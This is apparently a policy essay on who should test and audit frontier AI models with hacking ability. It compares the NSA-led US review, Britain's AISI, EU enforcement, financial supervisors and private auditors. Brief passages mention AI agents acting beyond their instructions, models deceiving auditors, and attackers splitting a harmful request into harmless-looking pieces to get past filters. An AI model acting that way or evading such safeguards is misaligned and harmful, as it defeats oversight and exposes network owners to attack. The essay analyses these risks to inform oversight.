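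The process starts with a benchmark, a standard set of tests. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks, had 60 days to develop a classified way to assess "the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". They share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer has no guarantee of seeing its own model's result.

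The next step is to decide which models pass the threshold and become "covered frontier models". The order contains no public definition of the term. It leaves the determination to the NSA's director, who must consult the National Cyber Director (the president's chief cybersecurity adviser), the White House science adviser and the head of CISA. In the order, "such a determination" could mean the choice of threshold, the verdict on a particular model, or both.

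A developer cannot refuse the designation. Christopher Koopman, who runs a technology policy group called the Abundance Institute, made this objection in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026): "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The designation carries no penalty under the order, but a bank or a foreign government might hesitate to buy a model that the NSA had designated.

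Access is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model in development would be covered and, if so, give the government access for up to 30 days, subject to conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. This period comes before the planned release to "other trusted partners", although press reports often describe it as coming before public release. If the order had been in force in April, any government access to Mythos Preview would have come before Anthropic gave the model to its Project Glasswing partners.

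The developer and the government can then choose the trusted partners together, to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The order has no criteria for who qualifies, so a rejected applicant would have no published rule to cite in an appeal. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that the choice could affect competition, because some companies may get the most capable models before their rivals. Anthropic chose its Glasswing partners itself, whereas officials would share that responsibility under the order.

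Under its final provision, section 3 may not be read as authorizing "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The White House was blunter in a social media post quoted by PBS: "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models". But the provision limits only section 3, and section 5 preserves whatever authority other laws give to federal departments, so any agency that already had the power to stop a release kept it.

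The order covers capability and some questions of access, but it doesn't provide for any test of a developer's safeguards or containment. It assigns newly found flaws to a separate clearinghouse, now called Gold Eagle. The Congressional Research Service adds that developers may decline to take part, that the criteria for covered models may be too narrow, and that the review may be too short to identify the risks. The agencies also have to do the work within their existing budgets.

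### The framework completed in August

On 3 August the White House said it had completed the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went through the framework with invited companies on 4 August, and most public information about its contents comes from people who heard about those meetings.

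Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) cites sources who say that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state of the art" or a national security risk. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with limited staff access and detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration take part, so the review seems to extend beyond the NSA, although the order leaves the designation to the NSA's director.

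Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release. This makes the test more relevant to the product customers will get, but it gives up early warning. OpenAI restricted internal work on Astra in August because of tests during development, and a government review just before release would have come too late to prompt those restrictions.

Excluding open models is harder to justify on grounds of risk. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, so its developer cannot withdraw it or keep its filters in place. But the administration has another goal for these models. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross wants American open-source AI to become a leading choice around the world, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). Open models have generally trailed the best closed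 ones, which may limit the harm from excluding them, but the gap could close.

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had submitted Astra for review and called the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the companies nor the government has to publish the results or say who took part.

A lawsuit has produced a little more evidence. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework and related records under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director withheld all 30 records it had found. Its index of those records, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review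 Framework* (2026), lists a seven-page framework dated 31 July and 28 messages to AI companies naming the trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model.

Those messages date from 25 June to 17 September, so the government was approving partners about five weeks before it finished the framework. It says it took the names from confidential customer lists it had received for national security purposes. The number of messages suggests that officials are using the scheme regularly, but doesn't show which companies or models are involved. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms the refusal, which came despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. As of early November, the framework was still unpublished, and Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons for withholding it.

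### Compulsion in June

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, the Commerce Department imposed a compulsory restriction on foreign nationals. This led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5 altogether. The restriction lasted until 30 June.

Section 3 of the order cannot have been the legal basis, because it rules out its own use for compulsory licensing. The form of the restriction suggests export controls, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers. Under those controls, giving a foreign national access to certain technology can count as an export even inside the United States. It is less certain that the rules cover an online AI service, since Fable's customers receive answers but never the model itself. The Congressional Research Service mentions the action against Anthropic as an alternative to the order's voluntary approach,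 but does not name the legal authority for it.

In practice, the restriction went much further than its wording. Anthropic shut out Americans as well, probably because an online service cannot easily establish every user's nationality. The measure also took Mythos 5 away from vetted defenders who were using it to protect their systems.

Quick action may have been justified if officials had learned of an urgent danger, and export controls are much faster than legislation. But without published criteria, outsiders could not tell why the models were unacceptable on 12 June and acceptable on 30 June. Anthropic might have improved its safeguards, or the government might have changed its mind. Other developers could not learn from the case how to avoid the same restrictions.

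The episode also makes the review seem less voluntary, because a developer that has seen a competitor lose two products for 18 days has a strong reason to cooperate, even if the order allows it to refuse. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how the restriction affects companies' compliance. Protect Democracy distrusts such broad discretion partly because, it says, the administration has already retaliated against AI companies that set limits on the use of their technology.

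Legislation could make compulsory testing more predictable. On 10 November Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would require developers to submit certain models to the NSA.

| | Executive Order 14409 | June restriction | American AI Security Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models affected | Those above a classified cyber threshold | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Those covered by regulations that the Commerce Department would write |
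| Main decision-maker | NSA director | Commerce Department | NSA, through its recommendations |
| Can the developer refuse? | It can refuse access but not the label | No | No |
| Duration | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | 18 days | 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 |
| Effect on release | No formal power to block it | Anthropic withdrew both models | Release generally depends on following the NSA's recommendations |

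The bill would cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as cyber attacks, and developers would have to resubmit a model after substantial changes. They could release a model if the government missed its deadline, so the government could not delay them indefinitely. Since the Commerce Department would have to write regulations, the public would probably learn more about which models were covered than it can under the order. But the NSA would still run the tests and recommend what the developer must do, and nobody outside the government would check its work.

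### Independent assessors and public criteria

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for concentrating authority in the NSA's director, who both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. No outside expert is in a position to catch mistakes, so a dangerous model could escape designation unnoticed if the benchmark contained a faulty exercise or the testers failed to draw out the model's abilities.

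The federation, a non-profit policy organisation, wants the Defense Department to appoint outside assessors from the federally funded research and development centres, which are run by contractors. Its candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which have secure facilities and experience in cybersecurity. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they would not rely on fees from the AI companies whose models they assessed.

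The assessor would act as an intermediary between the developer and the agencies, but cleared officials would still make the final decision. The federation compares this with FedRAMP, the US government's programme for authorising cloud services. However, FedRAMP assessors can work from published security requirements, while these assessors would check models against a classified benchmark. They might catch more of the NSA's mistakes, but the public would have to trust them as well as the agency.

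The centres' ties to government also limit their independence. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) says that each centre must have a long-term strategic relationship with the agency that supports it. This relationship is meant to help the centre give objective advice, and it does help staff understand the agency's needs well. But the NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors and already has contracts with them. A centre that found serious faults in the NSA's tests would be criticising part of an important client. The proposal therefore does more to protect the assessment from AI companies than from the NSA.

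Using an assessor would also take time, which is scarce in a 30-day review. The federation thinks the extra burden is manageable because the centres already have the contracts, buildings and technical staff they would need. The work might be easier still if the centres assessed the benchmark in advance and only sampled each model's results.

The federation's other proposal is for NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners based on an organisation's function. For example, a water company might qualify because it runs essential systems, and a software project because many other products depend on it. This is the easier reform, since publishing the criteria would reveal little about the tests. Any good reasons the government has for keeping a developer's customer list private don't apply to the rules for choosing partners from it.

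### How much has to be secret

The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold, but not the voluntary framework. When reporters asked about the framework in August, a White House official told Axios that the government was not obliged to "broadcast" everything unclassified. By October, the government was withholding the framework partly under the Freedom of Information Act's national security exemption, which protects classified information, so it may have classified some or all of the framework by then. Either way, companies outside the meetings cannot read the rules that might apply to them.

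Groups on both the left and the right oppose this secrecy. On 9 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Center for Democracy and Technology wrote to Trump with more than twenty other groups, including the left-leaning Center for American Progress and the free-market Americans for Prosperity. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that the government may need to withhold some parts of the framework, but asks it to publish the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. The groups argue that Congress needs this information because it is considering its own rules for the same models.

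The letter also argues that secrecy favours the largest companies, which know what the government expects and can plan their releases around it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that officials had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. This disadvantage matters less for companies whose models are too weak or too open for the framework to cover than for a small developer that is approaching the threshold and cannot find out where it is.

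Hickok is concerned about oversight. The order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress or give a role to the Government Accountability Office. Security staff at companies that run essential services may never learn how capable a tested model is, although they are among the people the order is meant to help. Members of Congress could still question officials in closed hearings, but that wouldn't help a hospital decide how urgently to replace its old software.

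A columnist at Semafor defends the secrecy on the grounds that the government has little to hide yet. He argues that most knowledge of AI safety is in the private sector and that nobody can certify a model as "safe". In his view, the real use of the framework is to give the government a head start, which is worth keeping private because it could be valuable for offensive cyber operations as well as defence. This argument plausibly supports giving the government an early look at new models, but it is a weak defence of the framework as an audit, because customers and the public cannot rely on a conclusion they never see.

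The case for secrecy is stronger for the tests themselves. The government could keep the exploits and practice targets classified but publish the framework, describe the kinds of ability it tests and report how many models it reviewed each year. Examination boards similarly publish the syllabus but keep the questions secret until the day. Whether to publish the exact threshold is a harder question, because a developer who knew it might stop just short of it to avoid designation.

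The NSA has published useful guidance on closely related matters. On 16 October it joined NIST and CISA in issuing ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which an AI system acts beyond its instructions, described in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The practices include strict limits on network access, ways to stop a system quickly, and independent external audits. An auditor could turn much of this guidance into criteria for containment. But the government has become more secretive about capability. In June it told CAISI, its civilian testing centre, to stop publishing assessments, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

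### An agency that uses vulnerabilities

The NSA also breaks into foreign computers to collect intelligence, and its director commands US Cyber Command, the military organisation that conducts cyber operations. The nominee for the post listed both roles in written answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) and promised to balance them. So when the NSA assesses the danger of a model that is good at finding flaws, it may also want to use that model.

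In audit terms, the NSA is a second party, because it wants to use these models itself. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a separate memorandum that directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that Cyber Command has been building systems that let its operators switch between models from different suppliers.

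If a model under review found a serious flaw in a widely used router, a purely defensive tester would tell the manufacturer, but the NSA might want to keep the flaw secret for use in espionage. A separate government process governs when agencies may do so. There is no public evidence that the NSA has withheld a flaw found this way, but the reviews are secret, so outsiders cannot check.

The conflict of interest is worse for foreign companies. Ropes & Gray warns that sending a model to an American signals intelligence agency could raise security concerns in a developer's home country. A French developer might reasonably fear that the NSA would use the review to learn how to attack French customers. If foreign developers don't submit their models, the agency will know least about the ones that the United States has the least control over.

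The NSA is a good tester largely because it has experience attacking computers, and its duties also include protecting American systems. It recently issued a public warning even though secrecy might have been useful for espionage. On 2 December the agency said that leading AI companies had told it of discoveries affecting the security of some encryption systems currently in use, according to Associated Press' *Tech Companies Back U.S. Call to Upgrade Encryption Systems* (2026). The government called on organisations to upgrade their encryption, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publicly supported the call.

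One case is not enough to establish how the NSA would treat every flaw, especially one that only it knew about. As a compromise, the NSA could help design realistic tests while a civilian body runs them and receives reports of any flaws found. The tests would then draw on the NSA's knowledge of attacks without giving it the first chance to exploit those flaws. The civilian body would need its own secure facilities and enough skilled staff to challenge the NSA's advice.

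## The case for public testing institutes and regulators

In November 2023, Britain and the United States each set up a civilian body to test advanced AI. Such a body neither profits from selling models nor breaks into foreign networks, so it avoids the main conflicts of interest that developers and the NSA have. It can publish its results because it serves the public, including the customers and hospitals that need them. A legislature can also give it the power to require developers to hand over a model, so that testing doesn't depend on their agreement.

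American car safety regulation combines these advantages. Government researchers crash cars into walls, publish the data and set national standards, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, an Associated Press report in La Nación that compares the car and AI industries. For AI, the work is divided among several bodies. The institutes in London and Washington test models that developers agree to share, but cannot punish developers who refuse. The European Commission can punish them, but has had that power over AI models only since August 2026.

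### The British and American institutes

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of Britain's science department, studies what advanced AI can do and develops and tests ways to reduce its risks. It had just over 30 staff in London in May 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*, and has since attracted skilled technical people despite paying less than private companies. Its budget is roughly $80 million a year, about eight times that of its American counterpart.

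Major developers give AISI access to their models before release under voluntary agreements. AISI can run its cyber tests without the safeguards that customers would face. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) describes one such test, a simulated attack that two OpenAI models completed. AISI also tries to defeat the safeguards, so it examines two of the four objects of audit, capability and safeguards. In October the government asked it to help develop ways of containing AI agents that get out of control.

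AISI publishes results for individual models and a regular survey called the Frontier AI Trends Report. The first edition, in December 2025, drew on two years of testing but was not intended to make policy recommendations, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Most of AISI's work is therefore evaluation rather than audit. AISI also cannot stop a release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that it has no legal power even to make a company share a model.

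AISI may soon help write criteria as well. It is expected to propose international technical standards for the G20 countries to discuss, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants independent experts to be able to check how developers manage their risks, and has offered AISI's help. So far he has asked the companies to cooperate but has not announced a law requiring them to.

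The American institute belongs to NIST. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its new mandate was to help companies develop voluntary standards, make agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that might threaten national security, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also wanted it to "enhance US innovation", so the centre has some responsibility for promoting the industry it tests.

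The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The name matches a late-September executive order that told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", as described in TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. The centre's budget is $10 million a year. Its new director lost the job within days in April, the replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

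CAISSI also depends on developers' consent. Earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes, however, that these agreements did not provide for public reporting or include every frontier developer. The centre takes part in the White House's pre-release reviews but, like the rest of NIST, it is not a regulator and cannot block a release.

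It also publishes much less than AISI. In June the government told it to stop publishing assessments, and in August members of Congress began to ask why its reports had stopped. A little of its work still becomes public through partners. In October, for example, Scale AI published a test of AI risks in chemistry through a partnership with the centre (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). A hospital that wants a government assessment of a new model's hacking ability will currently learn more from the British institute than from the American one, even though most of the leading developers are American.

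### How Britain lost and regained early access

AISI relies on developers' goodwill for early access to models, and on 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to AISI. This was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* quotes a letter in which AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had the model. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

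Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official told Politico that these were American companies and that the policy applied to every new frontier model.

The administration had changed its mind by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models for UK testing*. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access, which is also the time between the two newspaper reports, so the interruption may have been longer or shorter. Ministers never confirmed that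 AISI had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

AISI gained and then lost the access without any decision of its own or of the British Parliament. It had agreements with the companies, but a request from the companies' own government was apparently enough to suspend those agreements. Narayan acknowledged that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". A tester that can lose its access so easily might also hesitate to publish bad news about a developer, although AISI has continued to report alarming results for OpenAI's models.

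A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in the country. In ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, Stuart Harvey, who runs a data company, suggests a similar rule for transparency. But a developer could stay out of the British market, and someone abroad could still use the model to attack a British hospital. The government's announced changes to its cyber security bill concern incidents, not access to models.

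AISI can test open-weight models without permission, and has already compared the cyber capabilities of Chinese ones, such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with those of closed models. If American developers stopped cooperating, AISI could continue that work but could no longer test the strongest models before release. A willing developer can also explain odd results and help testers get the best performance from its model, which a legal order might not secure.

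### The European Union's legal powers

The EU's AI Act imposes special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which broadly means models that match the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission, the EU's executive, can designate others. A regulator can check this threshold fairly easily, but it is only loosely related to hacking ability. A smaller model trained specifically to find software flaws might fall below it. Executive Order 14409 at least targets cyber capability directly.

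Since 2 August 2025, developers of models with systemic risk have had to notify the Commission and test the models with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a model behave badly. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers developers a recognised way to comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's duties. Those that do must always consider four risks, including "cyber offence", which the code describes as covering automated vulnerability discovery and exploit generation, so it applies to the systems at issue here. Each company must explain its risk tiers and its criteria for acceptable risk to a regulator, which is an improvement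 on the companies' voluntary frameworks. But each company still sets those tiers and criteria itself, so there is no common standard for acceptable risk.

The code also requires developers who sign it to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models. A developer can skip this if the new model is at least as safe as one already shown to be acceptable, or if the developer has searched properly for an evaluator and found none. The first exception would be hard to use for a model that is better at hacking than any before it. The second is more plausible, because few outsiders have the skills and secure premises for such work. When an evaluator is available, the developer chooses it, which limits the evaluator's independence.

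The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access that may extend to source code. It can also order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are much stronger than AISI's, but developers don't need the Commission's approval to release a model, so it would usually intervene after release.

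In early December 2026 these powers were four months old, too new to judge by results. Any case opened since August would probably still be at an early stage. Under the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine two years later. If a case about an AI model took as long, several newer generations of models would be out before it ended.

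The Act applies to American developers that put their models on the European market, but Mythos 5.1 points to a possible gap. If no organisation outside the United States had the model at its release, Anthropic could argue that it had not yet put the model on that market. Withholding a dangerous model from Europeans might then also keep it from European regulators, even though European networks would be just as exposed if the model leaked.

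### Financial supervisors

A government can also regulate the organisations that use these models. On 2 September 2026, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises banks and other financial firms, published a review of how firms were using, testing and preparing for AI models with cyber capabilities. The Bank of England published an article on designing harnesses the same day. According to a summary on Mondaq, a site for professional commentary, neither document introduced new rules.

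Firms told the FCA that the value they got from a model depended less on the model than on the harness around it. Testing a model before release can therefore miss much of what determines how a bank's system will perform. It also cannot cover the bank's own controls, such as who may use the system, which networks it can reach and when a person must approve its actions, because the bank may not have built them yet. A financial supervisor can examine both the harness and the controls.

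The review also found that even after experts reject many of the flaws a model reports, the genuine ones can put heavy pressure on the staff who fix them. Models can also combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, so a bank that prioritizes repairs only by each flaw's severity rating may remain open to such an attack. Some firms have begun asking their suppliers how they check and repair flaws that AI finds.

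The FCA's authority over a London bank doesn't depend on where the model was made, so the White House could not have interrupted this work as it apparently interrupted AISI's. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the FCA can also order an outside expert's report on a firm, choose the expert and make the firm pay. This combines public authority with private expertise and could help the FCA check how banks contain these systems. But the FCA cannot change a model or inspect its developer's safeguards, and no regulator supervises criminals who use the same model.

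### Bills in the US Congress

The main American bills on compulsory testing would assign it to different agencies. The American AI Security Act would give the job to the NSA. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would give it to the Department of Energy. Developers of the most advanced models would have to take part in the department's testing programme before release or face fines of at least $1 million a day. The department is civilian and its laboratories are used to handling secrets, but some of them design nuclear weapons, so it has closer ties to the security agencies than NIST does.

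The Congressional Research Service mentions two other proposals. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 (H.R. 6356) would require evaluations of certain models before deployment, although, as its title suggests, it mainly addresses discrimination, not hacking. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, still a discussion draft, would outline security testing for frontier models and frameworks for transparency and assessment.

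Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them, but the political conditions will be better. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin writes that Democrats will have at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats after the November elections. He thinks an AI bill could probably win the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, the tactic of blocking a bill by prolonging debate.

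But President Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Wiblin, who favours strong legislation, expects it would be hard to win that many votes without weakening the rules until they do little good. He thinks narrower measures, such as protecting models from theft, have better prospects. Meanwhile, some states have written audit requirements into law.

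### Who audits in nine other industries

Stein and colleagues looked for a pattern in how governments and private auditors divide the work elsewhere. Six of their nine cases are aircraft certification, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, credit ratings and large online platforms. The other three are cybersecurity at nuclear power stations, government contractors and electricity networks. All the cases are American except the online platforms.

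For each industry, researchers estimated how uncertain the risk was, how badly it could harm outsiders, how hard an audit was to carry out and how sensitive the information involved was. They call the combination "criticality". Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where criticality was high and a few firms dominated the market. In nuclear cybersecurity, for example, public inspectors collect evidence alongside the plants' own staff and judge it themselves. Private bodies do most of the auditing of radio devices, because the potential harm is lower and there are too many products for officials to test.

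Stein and colleagues draw a three-step rule from this. A government first asks whether the audit is critical. If it is, a public body or an auditor appointed by one should carry it out. Firms should choose their own auditors only when the risks are well understood and the tests are standardised. The government then considers who has the necessary staff, skill and access, or could acquire them efficiently. Private auditors are a better fit when many audits are needed and none requires sensitive information. Finally, the government picks the type of auditor whose strengths match those needs.

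For advanced AI, they want public bodies to take part directly in tests of critical risks when the tests require more than ordinary access to the model, for example to build extensive tools around it or look at its internal workings. Private auditors under public oversight could handle standard tests that use only the model's inputs and outputs, as well as most audits of a company's security and governance. For vulnerability-discovery systems, this rule might divide the work as follows.

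| Object of audit | Auditor the rule would favour | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A public body or its appointed experts; private firms for standard benchmarks | Thorough tests need rare skills and can produce working exploits |
| Safeguards and access | A public body for attacks on the filters; a private auditor for user checks and records | A successful jailbreak is dangerous to share, while access records are familiar audit material |
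| Containment | A private auditor under public oversight, with security clearance if needed | Security auditing is an established profession |
| Handling of flaws | A private auditor under public oversight | Most of the evidence is in dated records, though lists of unrepaired flaws need protection |

The rule works better as a checklist than as proof that public auditors do a better job. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they describe existing arrangements without measuring how well those arrangements work. They also use rough indicators, estimating public concern from the number of news search results and the rarity of skills from salaries. An established arrangement can also be a bad one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage investments that later failed, and the banks selling those investments had paid for the ratings. Still, two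 of the conditions that favour public auditors clearly apply to tests of hacking ability, because the tests are not standardised and the results can be dangerous.

### Staff, speed and capture

Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body auditing advanced AI in a jurisdiction like the United States would need hundreds of staff. A single threat could occupy up to a dozen auditors. At $200,000 per employee, CAISI's $10 million would pay for 50 people and leave nothing for computing. AISI's budget is much closer to what the work requires, but it also has to cover biology, chemistry and other risks. Congress could afford to close CAISI's funding gap, and OpenAI itself has asked policymakers to give the centre more money.

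Speed is harder to achieve through funding. AISI took five months to build its latest cyber test, which GPT-6.2 Astra solved in just over five hours. Anthropic and OpenAI released three new models between them on 22 September alone. Stein and colleagues suggest that public bodies keep a pool of accredited experts to call on at short notice. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that AISI help set requirements for private testers, with Britain's national accreditation service certifying the firms that meet them. Either arrangement would let a public body check more models, but it would then have to spend part of its time checking the outside testers.

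A public auditor can also become too close to the industry it oversees, a problem known as regulatory capture. The US aviation regulator let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. AI testers face similar pressures because developers know their own models best. AISI needs the goodwill of the companies it tests, and it has a research partnership with one of them, Google DeepMind.

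The British government is also a customer. In the speech that confirmed AISI's renewed access, Narayan announced that ministers would use frontier models to find weaknesses in government systems, Infosecurity Magazine reported. Earlier government trials had found more than 400 flaws, which staff then repaired. This use is sensible, but it makes the government partly a second party, with its own reasons to want the models available.

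In Washington, the greater risk to independence comes from the White House. In the spring, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage CAISSI, and by October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the centre's staff had also been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think closer ties could bring the centre more influence and money. But one of the two officials Lutnick invited is the National Cyber Director, whose office reportedly asked developers to keep models from British testers and has refused to release the government's own testing framework.

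Regular publication would make interference easier to notice, since outsiders could compare the test results with what the government then did. A law could require a public tester to publish a report on every model it examines, within a fixed time and without exploits or other dangerous details. It could also protect the tester's director from dismissal for unwelcome findings. AISI publishes far more than CAISI, but it is part of a government department, so ministers could stop it from doing so.

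## The case for independent private auditors

A public tester works for a government, which can cut its budget or tell it to stop publishing. A private auditor with several clients and its own right to publish is harder to silence. It also has no interest in selling AI models, as a developer does, or in breaking into foreign networks, as a government might. But in most industries, the company being audited pays the auditor. The case for private auditors therefore depends heavily on the rules about who may audit, what they get to see and who pays them.

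The most detailed plan for such rules is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), published about three months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It describes a system in which private firms and non-profits examine the leading AI developers under public supervision. Some of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that could benefit from the plan, such as METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models, and the AI Underwriting Company, which has its own certificate for AI agents. These ties are a reason to look closely at how the plan deals with conflicts of interest, though they don't make the plan wrong.

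### What private firms can do more easily than governments

Private auditors can grow quickly when there is demand for them, because a firm can raise its fees or find investors. A public institute has to wait for the next budget and hire at government salaries. Brundage and colleagues argue that most governments struggle to build up and keep enough technical experts, and that AI changes faster than public bodies can adapt.

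Firms can also specialise. Apollo Research concentrates on whether models deceive people, and SecureBio on biological risks. Penetration testing is already an established profession for hacking. A lead auditor could hire penetration testers to attack a model's filters and accountants to check the records of who has access to it.

A firm that works in several countries could examine a developer once and report to customers and regulators in all of them. When British officials apparently lost early access to American models in September, a private American auditor might have kept that access and told British hospitals what it found. However, Brundage and colleagues note that export controls can stop foreign nationals from seeing some technical information, and that Chinese law restricts which data may leave China. They knew of no outside testing of Chinese models before release.

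Leaving most audits to private firms would also avoid giving more power over AI to governments, which already write the laws on it, enforce them and, through agencies such as the NSA, use the models themselves. But Brundage and colleagues consider a purely private system inadequate. They want governments to set minimum standards for auditors' independence and competence, accredit or supervise the firms, and punish negligent work.

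### What the auditors would examine

As the paper defines them, auditors verify a developer's claims about safety and security and compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. Both tasks require information that the developer doesn't publish. The proposal covers developers of general-purpose models no more than a year behind the best, and focuses on those that keep their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) private. A bank that uses someone else's model isn't covered unless its harness (the software around the model) significantly extends what the model can do, in which case the bank could count as a developer. The proposal might miss a small model that is excellent at hacking but mediocre at everything else. The paper acknowledges this gap and suggests closing it with extra thresholds for particular risks.

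The auditors would consider deliberate misuse, such as cyber attacks; unintended behaviour; theft of models and data, or tampering with them; and social harms, such as emotional dependence on AI. All but the last matter for a system that finds vulnerabilities.

Auditors would study the whole company, including its models and safeguards, its computing hardware and how it uses it, and how its managers make decisions, because a correct finding about one product can mislead people about the rest. An auditor might approve Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's model, without ever seeing how the company controls Mythos 5, the restricted version. The company might loosen a filter a week after the audit. A model that refuses a direct request to attack a network might still help an attacker who divides the job into harmless-looking pieces. Even good filters on a public service don't help if a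 thief can copy the weights and run the model without the filters.

An audit can also go out of date within days. Under the paper's proposal, each conclusion would state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and would lapse when those conditions change. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as management, once or twice a year. They would review each major release or serious incident when it happens, and monitor frequently changing settings automatically.

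### Four levels of assurance

Since no single audit could check all of this thoroughly, the paper defines AI Assurance Levels, which grade audits by how much confidence they justify. Auditors accept much of what the company tells them at the lowest level, but at the highest they assume the company may be trying to deceive them.

| Level | Time and estimated cost | Main access | What the auditor could still miss |
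|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Use of several versions of a model, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Abilities that only skilled elicitation reveals; gaps between documents and practice; any concealment |
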